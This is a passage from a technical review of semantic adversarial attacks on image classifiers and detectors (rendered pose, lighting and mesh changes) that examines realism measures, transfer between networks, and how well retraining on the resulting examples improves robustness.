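| Normals, lighting and material | 94.4% | 18.1 | 94.9% | 16.4 |

The combined physical attack needed more than three times the visible change of a pixel attack, compared with about twice as much in the first version of the study. Changing the lighting alone needed about five times the change and still usually failed.

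A lighting attack has less control than a pixel attack because each lighting parameter affects many pixels at once. Suppose brightening a car's door and darkening its bonnet would both help the attack. A pixel attack can make both changes, but a stronger lamp brightens both surfaces, so its effects on the loss partly cancel. Surface normals avoid this problem because they are stored separately for each pixel.

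The same order appeared in a different task, answering questions about pictures of simple 3-D shapes. In the first version, Zeng and colleagues' attacks changed a network's answers in 100% of cases through the pixels, 78% through the normals, 50% through the lighting and 19% through the material.

These comparisons suit pixel attacks, because Zeng and colleagues capped the change to each pixel at 18 of the 255 intensity levels to keep it invisible. A semantic attack can make an obvious change as long as the object still matches its label, so it requires a different check.

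### Whether the label is still true

Changing the scene can make an image's label unreliable in two ways. If a bus is turned so that only its flat rear end shows, the label is still correct, but a person may not be able to tell the bus from a van. If the mesh is badly bent, the object may no longer be a bus. The renderer can't detect either problem, because it draws any mesh from any angle.

Jain and colleagues showed 15 images to each of 30 people, who identified 98% of the objects correctly and rated the images' realism at 6.35 out of 10 on average. VGG-16 classified between 48.5% and 65.7% of the images correctly after the three full attacks. So people could still recognise the object in most of the images that the classifier got wrong.

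A 98% average could include much lower accuracy on individual classes. People could misclassify most of the 127 buses and still score 98% overall, because 2% of the 3,670 test images is 73 images. Human accuracy on buses would be especially useful to know, since VGG-16 fell from 96.9% to zero on them.

The appendix on ResNet-50 gives automatic realism scores but no survey, and the pose steps for that network were three times as large, so the 98% figure may not apply to it. The realism rating is also hard to interpret without a comparison, because even an unaltered object looks artificial when pasted in front of a flat background.

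The street scenes got a lower realism rating, 4.74. Jain and colleagues attribute this to 3D-SDN's poor rendering. They add that the attack doesn't alter the position or orientation of objects, which is odd because the attack they chose moves and rotates the cars, if only by small steps. The rendering explanation is more convincing, given 3D-SDN's artefacts.

Alcorn and colleagues collected 150 real photographs that Inception-v3 had misclassified, five for each object, and posed their 3-D models to match. Inception-v3 also misclassified 98.3% of the renders that matched photographs of unusual poses, but it correctly classified about 45% of those that matched photographs resembling typical ImageNet pictures. At least some of the strange poses therefore occur outside the simulator and cause errors there too. The comparison doesn't measure how many random poses a person could name, and many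 of those that Inception-v3 got wrong may be hard for people as well.

### What LPIPS and FID measure

Jain and colleagues also scored realism with two standard measures that need no human judges. One is LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which is also the basis for the realism weights in information worth. It runs an altered image and its original through the same pretrained network and subtracts the responses position by position at several layers. The score is a weighted sum of the squared differences, so identical images score zero. The weights in this sum were fitted to people's judgements of which pictures look alike.

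FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares two sets of images. An Inception network converts each image into a list of features, and the method summarises each set by the mean μ of those features and their covariance Σ, which records how they vary together. The distance is

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + trace(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, this reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Two sets with means of 3 and 4 and standard deviations of 1 and 3 would have an FID of 1 + 4 = 5.

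The next table lists both scores and ResNet-50's accuracy for some of the classes under the Carlini-Wagner attack. Lower scores are supposed to mean more realistic images.

| Class | Test images | Accuracy | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 775 | 99.7% | 0.19 | 2.57 |
| Car | 1,549 | 68.3% | 0.41 | 3.91 |
| Bus | 127 | 74.0% | 0.68 | 12.88 |
| Boat | 315 | 2.5% | 0.47 | 12.84 |
| Skateboard | 49 | 0% | 0.59 | 27.62 |
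| Tower | 25 | 0% | 0.51 | 29.80 |

LPIPS is a poor measure of realism for rotated objects. It compares the same positions in both pictures, so a rotated bus gets a high score even if the new picture looks natural. Buses have the highest LPIPS of all 12 classes, yet ResNet-50 classified about three-quarters of them correctly. The problem carries over to information worth, so its weights penalise large but harmless turns. A slightly crumpled mesh in the original pose may score well because its outline has hardly moved.

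FID doesn't require the pictures to line up, but it tends to come out too high when a set is small. Towers and skateboards have the worst scores in the table and also the fewest images. If Jain and colleagues computed the scores on the test images, some of the difference between classes is due to sample size. FID also doesn't use labels, so a set of sharp, natural pictures of buses seen end-on could score well even if nobody could recognise the buses.

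FID can differ widely from human ratings, as the street scenes show. Their average FID was 0.10, far below that of any ShapeNet class, although people rated them as less realistic. If the comparison set also came from 3D-SDN, both sets contained the same distortions, which would then have little effect on FID. The two experiments may also have used different layers of the network, which produce scores on different scales.

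Neither measure can replace asking people to label the images that fooled the classifier. A better survey would limit its altered images to these, with equal numbers from each class and the same 12 labels to choose from. It would also include unaltered renders, to measure how many mistakes people make anyway, and discard any counterexample that most people mislabel. For altered meshes, it would also need to ask whether such an object could exist, because people may call a badly bent object a car while thinking that no such car could exist.

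## Whether the examples also fool other models and renderers

People could still name most of the objects that VGG-16 misclassified. The errors could come from something specific to VGG-16's weights, or from views that are hard for any network trained on similar images. Testing a second network on the same images helps distinguish these explanations. If the second network fails too, the training data probably lack such views, and one set of examples might work for several models, which would save a lot of rendering.

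### Swapping examples between VGG-16 and ResNet-50

Jain and colleagues tested each network on the examples they had made against the other.

| Made on | Attack | Accuracy of that network | Accuracy of the other network |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Carlini-Wagner | 48.5% | 58.8% |
| VGG-16 | Iterative FGSM | 52.9% | 62.1% |
| VGG-16 | Projected descent | 65.7% | 71.6% |
| ResNet-50 | Carlini-Wagner | 69.7% | 76.1% |
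| ResNet-50 | Iterative FGSM | 46.8% | 50.9% |
| ResNet-50 | Projected descent | 61.2% | 66.7% |

Both networks scored above 98% on unaltered images, so every set lowers the accuracy of both. The two networks' accuracies on any one set are within about 10 points of each other, but each network's accuracy varies by 25 points or more from set to set. The size of the drop seems to depend more on how a set was made than on which network it was made for.

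ResNet-50 scores lower on Carlini-Wagner examples made against VGG-16 (58.8%) than on those made against ResNet-50 itself (69.7%). This is probably due more to a weak attack on ResNet-50 than to strong transfer. The attack prioritises small changes over lowering accuracy, and its pose steps of 0.9 radians were large enough to skip past views that the model would misclassify. Iterative FGSM examples made against ResNet-50 cut its accuracy to 46.8%, lower than any set of examples made against another model did.

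The overall figures hide large differences between classes. VGG-16 labelled none of the attacked buses correctly, but ResNet-50 labelled 85.8% correctly. The next table gives both networks' accuracy on the iterative FGSM examples made against ResNet-50.

| Class | Test images | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 775 | 99.3% | 87.8% |
| Car | 1,549 | 26.7% | 36.2% |
| Bench | 464 | 56.0% | 52.1% |
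| Bus | 127 | 67.7% | 7.8% |
| Boat | 315 | 2.5% | 56.2% |
| Train | 99 | 0% | 25.2% |
| Skateboard | 49 | 0% | 4.0% |
| Tower | 25 | 0% | 0% |

Turned buses fool VGG-16 whichever network the attack targets, while boats mainly fool ResNet-50. Both networks fail on skateboards and towers, though these classes are small. These shared failures may have a common cause, since both networks learned their features from ImageNet photographs and their final layers from the same renders. A network with a different training set might therefore not fail on the same classes.

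A transfer rate is usually the share of images fooling one model that also fool another. Jain and colleagues instead report accuracy on all the attacked images, including those on which the attack failed, so their tables only put limits on this rate. ResNet-50 got 73.3% of the cars in this set wrong and VGG-16 got 63.8% wrong. Those shares add up to 137.1%, so at least 37.1% of the cars must have fooled both. Repeating the calculation for all 12 classes shows that between 45% and 82% of the images that fooled ResNet-50 also fooled VGG-16.

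That range is too wide to establish a link between the two networks' errors. At the top of the range, VGG-16 would get only 12% of the remaining images wrong, and the two networks would clearly tend to fail on the same images. At the bottom, VGG-16 would get 53% of the remaining images wrong, so an image that fooled ResNet-50 would be slightly less likely than the others to fool VGG-16. A count of the images that fooled both networks would show whether the errors are linked, and the experimenters must have had the predictions needed to make one.

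### Why a transfer rate needs a base rate

If two networks each misclassify 90% of a set of images and their errors are unrelated, then 90% of the images that fool the first will also fool the second. If each misclassifies only 10%, this transfer rate falls to 10%. A high transfer rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the second network fails on comparable images that were not chosen to fool the first.

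Alcorn and colleagues report some of the highest transfer rates in this literature. For each of their 30 objects, they took 1,350 random poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with at least 90% confidence and tested two other ImageNet classifiers on them. For the median object, AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of these poses and ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4%.

But networks misclassify most random poses anyway. In a separate experiment on retraining, Alcorn and colleagues gave the original AlexNet a million random poses of each object, and its median error was 99.67%. Choosing poses that had fooled Inception-v3 raised the error by only about 0.2 points, to 99.9%. AlexNet had almost no room to do worse, so we can't tell from this result whether the two networks tend to misclassify the same poses. Alcorn and colleagues don't give ResNet-50's error rate on random poses.

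The wrong labels are more informative. AlexNet gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 in 10.1% of its errors, and ResNet-50 did so in 27.7%. Uniform guessing among 1,000 labels would produce a match about 0.1% of the time, but networks don't guess uniformly. If two networks tend to give a toppled bus the same wrong label across many poses, their labels will often match by chance. Comparing AlexNet's label for one pose with Inception-v3's label for another pose of the same object would measure that chance rate.

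Alcorn and colleagues tested YOLOv3, an object detector trained on a separate collection of photographs called MS COCO, on 13 objects that it recognised well in ordinary upright views. YOLOv3 failed on 75.5% of the poses that Inception-v3 had got wrong, but on only 19.0% of a sample that Inception-v3 had got right with high confidence. The 75.5% is again close to the base rate, since weighting the two groups by how often Inception-v3 is right about each object gives an error of roughly 71% over all random poses, if the high-confidence cases are typical. The contrast between the two groups is much better evidence than the 75.5% alone that the two systems have trouble with the same poses.

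Distance probably explains part of that contrast, since the objects Inception-v3 gets right are mostly near the camera, which makes them easier for any system to recognise. Comparing poses at the same distance would remove this effect. The average also combines very different results for different objects. YOLOv3 recognised the school bus in 0.3% of the poses that had fooled Inception-v3 and the moving van in 1.1%, but the umbrella in 67.2% and the jeans in 69.9%. YOLOv3's labels are also coarser. "Person" could count as correct for the jeans, and a single label, "truck", covers both moving vans and trailer trucks.

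Alcorn and colleagues suggest that the examples may transfer because the training photographs omit unusual poses, or because the networks are fragile even around familiar ones. To test the first explanation, they searched the roughly 1,300 training photographs in each object's class for close matches to a selection of the misclassified renders, and found none. They measured similarity with AlexNet's internal features, which may work poorly on strange poses, so the search could have missed some matches. Still, photographers seldom take pictures of overturned buses for either ImageNet or MS COCO, which would explain why systems trained on different collections fail on the same poses.

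The VGG-16 examples also lack a base rate. Iterative FGSM used the same pose range as the wide random sampler, and ResNet-50 misclassified 37.9% of the resulting images. Jain and colleagues don't report how often a single random turn from that range fools ResNet-50, only that the worst of five did so on 48.0% of images. The average for a single turn must therefore lie between 9.6% (a fifth of 48.0%) and 48.0%. Attacking VGG-16 is a good way to find images that fool ResNet-50 if that average is near 10%, but random turns would do just as well without any gradients if it is near 38%.

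### Weak transfer between detectors

Jain and colleagues also tested the street scenes made to fool SqueezeDet on a YOLOv3 detector that they had trained on KITTI, a set of real street photographs. YOLOv3's mean average precision fell by 3.8 points, from 91.28 to 87.50, compared with a fall of 28 points for SqueezeDet.

The small loss suggests that other detectors don't share most of SqueezeDet's errors on these scenes. It is also evidence that the filled-in patches of road behind moved cars don't confuse detectors in general, although they could still confuse SqueezeDet. Jain and colleagues conclude that examples for detection work best against the network used to generate them, but they don't rule out better transfer with other settings. They tried few settings because generating the images was slow.

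The street attack moved and rotated the cars in steps of only 0.01, while the attacks on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 could turn an object far from its usual view. A large turn can hide features that any network relies on, such as the front of a bus. Those features stay visible after a tiny turn, so the attack has to exploit something more specific to the network. This would explain the difference in transfer, but the two experiments also differ in task, renderer and training data. Running the same attack with several limits on the size of the change, and testing a second model each time, would isolate the effect of size.

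Large turns also affect some networks more than others. *Towards Viewpoint Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* reports that ViT-B/16, a transformer, resists adversarial viewpoints better than ResNet-50, and suggests that its architecture may be the reason. CMA-Search still found viewpoints from which transformers misclassify objects.

### Moving a deformed mesh to another renderer

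An example can also depend on the renderer. A slightly dented airplane may fool a classifier only because of how a simple shading model renders the dents, and it could stop fooling the classifier under more realistic lighting.

In *MeshAdv* (2018), Xiao, Yang and colleagues tested this with objects from seven classes, including airplanes, bicycles and chairs. They made the meshes with the Neural 3D Mesh Renderer and then rendered them again in an early, non-differentiable version of Mitsuba, which models light more realistically. The attack tried to produce a chosen wrong label while minimising

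adversarial loss + λ × sum of ‖Δv − Δw‖² over neighbouring vertices

where Δv and Δw are the displacements of two connected vertices and λ sets the weight of the second term. If two neighbours both move up by 0.01, they add nothing to the sum. If one moves up and the other down by 0.01, the squared difference is 0.0004. The attack can therefore bend a surface smoothly at little cost but pays for making it jagged.

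In the original renderer, the attack almost always made two classifiers, DenseNet and Inception-v3, predict the attacker's target label. When people saw an altered object for two seconds and had to choose between its true class and the target, they chose correctly in 99.3% of trials.

Xiao and colleagues then rendered the same meshes in Mitsuba with the same camera and lighting. DenseNet still misclassified 59.8% of the images and Inception-v3 misclassified 60.9%, but the models rarely predicted the target label. Inception-v3's error rate ranged from 32.1% for meshes aimed at "chair" to 83.3% for those aimed at "bicycle".

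Some of the errors in these figures could come from switching to Mitsuba rather than from the deformation. Xiao and colleagues kept only the camera and lighting settings at which the classifiers labelled every unaltered mesh correctly, but they checked this in the original renderer. Their main results don't include the classifiers' error rate on unaltered meshes rendered in Mitsuba. If that rate were 20%, for example, the deformation would account for only about 40 of the 60 points.

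They also attacked scenes whose camera and lighting settings they didn't know, although they did have the mesh, its outline in the picture and full access to the target network. The procedure had four steps:

1. Find the camera position that makes the mesh's outline match the one in the picture.
2. Adjust five directional lights and one even background light until the rendered object has similar colours.
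3. Deform the mesh in the differentiable renderer, while randomly varying the estimated camera and lights so that the attack tolerates errors in them.
4. Put the deformed mesh back into the original scene and render it in Mitsuba.

This method made a classifier label an airliner as a hammerhead shark. In another scene, adding a deformed rabbit model stopped a detector from finding a nearby chair. A render of the same scene with an unaltered rabbit served as a control. Both are single demonstrations, so they show that such an attack is possible but not how often it works.

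Random variation in the third step helps because the attack can't rely on one exact picture. In a related experiment, Xiao and colleagues measured the benefit of several camera angles by optimising each mesh over 5, 10 or 15 views and testing it on 20 new views from the same range of horizontal angles.

| Views used in the attack | New views fooled, 15-degree range | 35-degree range | 60-degree range |
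|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 45% | 28% |
| 10 | 73% | 58% | 38% |
| 15 | 79% | 74% | 48% |

Even the 28% is far above the 3.6% that Liu and colleagues got from five views. The smoother deformations may help, but Xiao and colleagues also tested within a limited range of angles, so the comparison isn't fair.

Changes of pose ought to still fool a classifier in a different renderer more often than small dents do, because a bus on its side has much the same outline in any renderer. Jain and colleagues didn't test this, though they could have re-rendered their altered scenes in Mitsuba.

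### Training one model on another's examples

Jain and colleagues retrained each network only on examples made against that same network. They did not retrain ResNet-50 on VGG-16's examples or the reverse, so whether one set could work for several models remains untested.

The class results give one reason to doubt that idea. VGG-16's set contains many buses that ResNet-50 already recognises, so training on them would improve it little, and ResNet-50 is weaker on boats. A mixed set made against both networks might address both weaknesses. So might random rotations of every class, which need no target network. A direct test would retrain ResNet-50 separately on its own examples, on VGG-16's and on random rotations of the same size, and then run a new attack on each retrained network.

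## Retraining on the examples and measuring the gain

Jain and colleagues retrain each classifier in a single round. They start from the original model, whose final layer has already been trained for 20 epochs (passes through the training set). They attack this model with one of the three gradient methods, replace a random half of the 12,843 training images with attacked versions of the same scenes, and train for another 20 epochs. Doing this for each method gives three retrained versions of VGG-16 and three of ResNet-50.

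Many of the replacement images probably weren't counterexamples. VGG-16 misclassified only 34.3% of the test images after projected descent and 47.1% after iterative FGSM. If the attacks did about as well on the training images, neither produced enough errors to replace half the set, so the other replacements must have been altered images that the network already labelled correctly.

Replacing images also removes ordinary views. Of the 53 mailboxes in the training set, only about 26 appear unaltered after the swap. Dreossi and colleagues avoided this by adding their counterexamples to the full original set. In the first round, precision on held-out counterexamples rose from 69.6% to 76.3% when they added 8% more images, to 82.0% with 17%, to 82.3% with 35% and to 80.0% with 50%. In the second round, 50% was clearly the best amount. Because the best amount differed between rounds, there is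 no obvious reason to fix the share at a half. The choice of images can matter more than the number. In a separate test, 250 images based on the patterns behind earlier failures gave a precision of 76.6%, compared with 77.0% for 750 failures found by uniform random sampling.

The appendix to the 2020 version doesn't specify whether the extra 20 epochs adjust every layer or again only the final one. If only the final layer changes, the network can reweight the features it already extracts from a turned bus but can't learn to extract new ones.

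### How adversarial training differs

Table captions in the study call this procedure adversarial training, but that term usually means making new examples against the current model throughout training. Mądry and colleagues express the aim as a min-max problem. With w for the classifier's weights and S for the set of permitted pixel changes, it is

min over w of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of ℓ(F_w(x + δ), y) ]

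Applying the same substitutions as for the attacks gives the version for scenes:

min over w of the average over (θ, y) of [ max over ‖π‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(F_w(R(θ + π)), y) ]

The inner maximisation is the attack, which looks for the permitted change that most increases the loss. The outer minimisation is training, which adjusts the weights to reduce that worst loss. The program attacks the current network on a small batch of scenes, updates the weights using the attacked images, and repeats this with the updated network on the next batch. If the largest loss for a scene ends up small enough, no permitted change can fool the classifier on that scene. This guarantee holds only if the attack finds the largest loss.

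The single round of retraining solves the inner problem once, for the original weights, and keeps the resulting adversarial examples fixed while the weights change. Suppose the loss on a bus is 0.1 from the front, 3.0 when it turns left and 1.5 when it turns right, so the attack turns the bus left. Training on front and left views might bring those losses to 0.1 and 0.2 but let the loss on the right rise to 2.5. The left view would no longer fool the classifier, but the worst loss would have fallen only from 3.0 to 2.5. Adversarial training would next turn the bus right, and might eventually bring the loss to 0.6 on both sides. At that loss the correct label has a probability of 0.55, which makes it the classifier's top prediction.

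The survey *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019) draws the same contrast between adding adversarial examples to the training data, which gives no guarantee against new kinds of attack, and min-max training, which is meant to make a model resist every attack in a defined class.

Computation is the obstacle to generating new adversarial examples in every epoch. Attacking 6,400 scenes once, with five steps each, takes about 32,000 passes through the renderer. Attacking all 12,843 scenes in each of 20 epochs, with the same number of steps, would take about 1.3 million. Jain and colleagues suggest semantic adversarial training in the 2019 version of their study but leave it to future work.

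### VGG-16 on old and new counterexamples

The next table gives the range of accuracies over the three attacks and, for the retrained models, over the three training sets as well.

| Test images | Number | Original VGG-16 | Retrained versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 3,670 | 98.6% | 97.8–98.0% |
| Fixed counterexamples | 3,670 | 48.5–65.7% | 90.7–95.9% |
| Regenerated counterexamples | 232 | 48.3–68.5% | 79.7–91.8% |

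Retraining removed most of the errors on fixed counterexamples, leaving an error rate of 4.1–9.3%. The gain was smaller but still large on regenerated counterexamples, where the error rate was about twice as high, at 8.2–20.3%.

The regenerated test is more informative because attackers and ordinary road conditions can expose errors that the old model didn't make. The fixed images also favour any new model, since the search picked them for fooling the old one. For example, ResNet-50 scored 6 to 10 points higher than VGG-16 on the examples made against VGG-16, without any retraining. Some of the gain on fixed counterexamples may therefore come simply from the new model making different errors.

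The small test set makes the regenerated figures less precise. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n images is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 2.6 points for 80% on 232 images. The 95% margin is therefore about 5 points either way, rising to 6.4 points for accuracies near 50%. VGG-16's improvement is too large to be explained by which images were in the set. Even its lowest retrained score, 79.7%, is 11 points above its highest original score, 68.5%, and the margin on that difference is about 8 points. However, these margins don't account for random variation between training runs, and the tables give only one figure per setting, with no repeated runs.

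A set of 232 images in the original proportions contains about 98 cars and 49 airplanes but only one mailbox and one or two towers, too few to tell whether retraining helped the rare classes.

The regenerated test also depends on how well its search finds adversarial examples. Jain and colleagues attacked the retrained models with the same three gradient methods, although Halton sampling had done far more damage to the original VGG-16. The gradient attack of Engstrom and colleagues did not reduce the accuracy of their ImageNet network trained with random rotations and shifts, but a grid search over the same range cut it from 66.0% to 32.9%. The retrained VGG-16 could have a similar hidden weakness, and checking for it with five Halton samples per image would have taken little compute.

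### ResNet-50 hardly improves against new attacks

The table gives the accuracy of each version of ResNet-50 under the three attacks. For the retrained versions, the first figure is for fixed counterexamples and the second for regenerated ones.

| Trained on | Iterative FGSM | Projected descent | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images only | 46.8% | 61.2% | 69.7% |
| Iterative FGSM examples | 94.6% / 50.0% | 93.8% / 33.1% | 94.1% / 69.8% |
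| Projected descent examples | 91.4% / 77.1% | 94.7% / 56.9% | 94.0% / 86.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner examples | 89.1% / 73.3% | 92.5% / 58.6% | 95.5% / 71.1% |

ResNet-50 appears to have gained as much as VGG-16 on fixed counterexamples, but most of that gain disappears on regenerated ones. When the new attack is the same kind that produced the training images, accuracy changes by 3.2 points for iterative FGSM, −4.3 for projected descent and 1.4 for Carlini-Wagner. All three changes are within the margin of error, so there is no sign that retraining against an attack made ResNet-50 more resistant to a fresh run of it.

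Against regenerated projected-descent examples, all three retrained models score below the original model's 61.2%. Two of the shortfalls are small enough to be chance, but the model trained on iterative FGSM examples falls short by 28 points, which is too much to be chance. Retraining also produced real gains, such as the rise from 69.7% to 86.2% against Carlini-Wagner for the model trained on projected-descent examples. According to the study's table caption, retraining gives some robustness against all the tested methods, but this is wrong for projected descent.

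The 61.2% and the other figures in the top row come from the full test set, because the baseline printed with the regenerated results seems to be a copying error. Its figures for the three attacks (54.7%, 68.5% and 48.3%) are identical to VGG-16's, and so is the column of clean accuracies. The results for the retrained models look like measurements on the 232-image set (56.9%, for example, is 132 images). VGG-16's own baseline differs by less than 3 points between the small and full sets, so the full-set figures for ResNet-50 are a reasonable substitute. With the misprinted baseline, the retrained models would look even worse against projected descent, with all three at least 9.9 points below the baseline.

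The two tests also rank the training sets differently. Averaged over the three attacks, the model trained on iterative FGSM examples scores highest on fixed counterexamples, at 94.2%, but lowest on regenerated ones, at 51.0%. On the regenerated counterexamples, the model trained on projected-descent examples scores 73.4% and the one trained on Carlini-Wagner examples scores 67.7%.

Iterative FGSM examples had the highest fractional information worth score on ResNet-50, but they produced the least robust model. The score was meant to identify useful training images, so this result counts against it.

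Their lack of variety may be the cause. Iterative FGSM takes only full steps, so it always ends a whole number of steps from where it began. A step is 0.45 radians (26 degrees) for ResNet-50 but only 9 degrees for VGG-16, which leaves much wider gaps between the views in ResNet-50's training data. The ResNet-50 attacks also range over far more views, but each scene still supplies only one altered image. Retraining ResNet-50 with VGG-16's step sizes and limits would test this explanation.

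### Whether generalisation improved

The abstract of the 2020 version claims that augmentation improves generalisation, while the text claims only that it does no harm. The results on unaltered images don't support the abstract's claim. With augmentation, VGG-16's accuracy on these images fell from 98.6% to between 97.8% and 98.0%, so errors rose from about 51 in 3,670 images to between 73 and 81.

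ResNet-50 lost more accuracy. Its retrained versions score 97.7%, 97.8% and 98.4%. The table of retraining results lists the original model at 98.6%, but this matches VGG-16's figure and is probably another copying error. An earlier table lists the original ResNet-50 at 99.7%, and the accuracies for the 12 classes in that table also give 99.7% overall. Measured from 99.7%, retraining raised the number of errors from about 11 to between 59 and 84.

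These losses are small compared with VGG-16's gain under attack and would be worth accepting for many uses. They are harder to justify for ResNet-50, which gained little against new attacks. Dreossi and colleagues found no such loss for their detector, whose precision on ordinary images rose from 98.5% to as much as 99.7% over three rounds. They kept the original images, which may explain the difference, but their task, network and length of training were also different.

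### The missing control

Jain and colleagues used random and Halton poses only to attack the original networks, and didn't retrain any model on them. Their results therefore don't show how much of the gain came from finding failures with gradients and how much came from showing the network more poses, which wouldn't require a differentiable renderer. They also didn't train the original model for another 20 epochs on unaltered images, which would have shown how much the extra training contributes by itself.

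Engstrom and colleagues compared training on random and worst-case rotations and shifts of flat images. They trained one set of networks on a random transformation of each image and another on the worst of ten random transformations for the current network. The second method approximates the min-max objective without using gradients to find the examples. They then tested every network with a grid search over rotations and shifts.

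| Training | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, grid | CIFAR10, clean | CIFAR10, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.0% | 31.4% | 92.6% | 2.8% |
| Random transformations | 66.0% | 32.9% | 90.0% | 58.9% |
| Worst of ten | 76.1% | 52.8% | 91.3% | 69.2% |

On CIFAR10, training with random transformations gained 56 points, compared with 66 for worst-of-ten training. On ImageNet, random transformations gained almost nothing and reduced clean accuracy by 10 points, while worst-of-ten training gained 21 points and left clean accuracy unchanged. On MNIST, random transformations raised accuracy under grid search from 26.0% to 95.8%, and choosing the worst of ten added only 1.5 points.

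How much picking hard examples helps thus depends heavily on the data. Twelve classes of rendered objects seem closer to CIFAR10 than to ImageNet's 1,000 classes of photographs, so random poses might well reproduce most of VGG-16's improvement. This is a guess that could be settled by retraining once on random poses.

More damaging examples aren't always better for training. Dreossi and colleagues' cross-entropy sampler found the most damaging failures but yielded the smallest gain in recall of any sampler. They credit Halton sampling's strong results to its variety. A study of chest X-rays, *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026), found a similar trade-off with generated images that weren't adversarial. Altered versions of existing scans were more realistic than newly sampled scans and made better training data when most of the scans had labels. The sampled scans were more varied and worked better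 when few had labels.

Another option is to train on each image together with its altered copy and penalise the network when its outputs for the two differ. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* reports that, with no extra computation, this kind of penalty cut worst-case errors on CIFAR10 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, by about 20% relative to earlier augmentation methods, including adversarial training. A 30% error rate, for example, would fall to 24%. A renderer can easily supply both versions of a scene, but the original must be kept for this method rather than replaced by the altered copy.

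### The street detector, and pixel against semantic training

In the 2019 version of the study, Jain and colleagues retrained SqueezeDet for 24,000 steps on 4,792 unaltered street images and 1,547 semantic adversarial examples. They trained a second detector for 6,000 steps on the 1,547 examples alone. For comparison, they repeated both runs with pixel attacks in place of the semantic examples. The table gives mean average precision.

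| Retrained on | Semantic examples | Unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further (original detector) | 57.8 | 86.2 |
| Semantic examples and unaltered images | 72.8 | 84.7 |
| Semantic examples only | 72.6 | 79.1 |
| Pixel examples and unaltered images | 56.7 | – |
| Pixel examples only | 55.4 | – |

Training on semantic examples recovered 15 of the 28 points lost to the attack. Mixing in unaltered images limited the drop on ordinary street images to 1.5 points, compared with 7.1 without them, so the mixture is the better choice. The test images appear to be the 882 made against the original detector, rather than new ones made against the retrained detector. The classifier results suggest that the gain would be smaller against a new attack.

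The 2020 version reports the same results as an improvement of 7 points on semantic examples and a loss of 15 on unaltered images, because it compares the retrained detector with scores of 65.9 and 99.4 from the earlier test on 50 images. The 2019 comparison is the right one because it uses the larger test for both the retrained detector and the original.

Pixel adversarial training gave no protection against semantic changes, and scores fell slightly. Engstrom and colleagues found much the same with rotations and shifts. Under a grid search over these changes, pixel adversarial training raised accuracy on CIFAR10 only from 2.8% to 6.0% and lowered it on MNIST from 26.0% to 1.2%.

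To get both kinds of robustness, Jain and colleagues tuned the detector for 6,000 steps on one kind of example and then for 6,000 on the other, and the order made a large difference.

| Order of training | Mean average precision, semantic examples | Mean average precision, pixel examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel, then semantic | 73.8 | 7.7 |
| Semantic, then pixel | 65.7 | 75.2 |

Training on pixel examples first and semantic examples second removed nearly all the robustness to pixel attacks, while the reverse order kept about half of the gain on semantic ones. Jain and colleagues suggest a geometric explanation, in which realistic images form a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values. In their account, semantic examples fill gaps in that surface, while pixel examples thicken it and make it less accurate. Training on semantic examples second therefore extends a surface that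 is already distorted.

A simpler explanation is that a network trained only on new examples tends to forget what it learned before, and both training orders show some loss. Forgetting alone doesn't explain why pixel robustness fell so much more, but pixel robustness may be more fragile because it has to hold against changes in a vast number of directions. The obvious next experiment would be to train on both kinds of examples in the same batches, which would avoid the problem of order.

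### A checklist for evaluating retraining

A researcher who wants to know whether semantic adversarial examples are worth the rendering should:

- Retrain comparison models on unaltered images, random poses, Halton poses and the worst of several random poses, with the same number of images and epochs as the model trained on gradient-found examples.
- Run a new attack on every retrained model, with the same limits on pose and vertices as for the original, and report accuracy on fixed counterexamples separately.
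- Include a search that doesn't use gradients, such as a grid over the pose angles, and count a scene as an error if any of the searches finds one.
- Attack the original model on the same test scenes, so that the baseline doesn't come from another set or another network.
- Use enough scenes. Near 80% accuracy, separating two models that differ by 5 points takes roughly 500 scenes for each, and the full test set of 3,670 would bring the margin on the difference below 2 points.
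- Give clean accuracy on the full test set, before and after, and break all results down by class.
- Train each model several times from different random starting points and report the spread.
- Ask people to label a sample of the new counterexamples, because the easy failures may be gone and the remaining ones may be views that nobody could name.
- Record how long each search takes to find a failure, as Dreossi and colleagues did.

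## Whether the gain reaches new objects, real photographs and current models

A classifier could do well on every item of that checklist and still fail outside the renderer. The retraining experiments described so far tested each model on renders made in much the same way as its training images, so they don't show whether the gain extends to objects with unfamiliar shapes, to photographs, or to large models already trained on enormous numbers of web images. Success on one doesn't guarantee success on the others. A network might learn to recognize one school bus from every side without getting better at other school buses, or it might get better at school buses in general but only in images from one renderer.

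### New objects of familiar classes

Alcorn and colleagues retrained AlexNet on strange poses of their 30 objects. For each object they took 1,350 poses that had fooled Inception-v3 with high confidence, chosen as in their transfer test. They kept 50 per object for validation and added the other 39,000 renders to ImageNet's training photographs. They tested the retrained network on a million new random poses of each object, and also on seven held-out objects, which were different 3-D models from seven of the same classes.

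The table gives the median error rates on random poses. A confident error is a wrong label given a probability of at least 0.7.

| Objects | Errors before | Errors after | Confident errors before | Confident errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 used in training | 99.67% | 6.7% | 87.8% | 1.9% |
| 7 held out | 99.81% | 89.2% | 48.2% | 33.3% |

AlexNet learned to recognise the training objects in nearly any pose, including poses absent from its training set, but it still misclassified different models of the same kinds of object about nine times in ten. Each class had only one training model, so the network could rely on a paint scheme or other detail unique to that model.

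The choice of labels also made it harder for AlexNet to generalise. Alcorn and colleagues put the renders into 30 new classes instead of the existing ones, and counted either label as correct in the test. AlexNet therefore had one label for school buses in photographs and another for school buses in strange poses, and nothing in the training linked the two.

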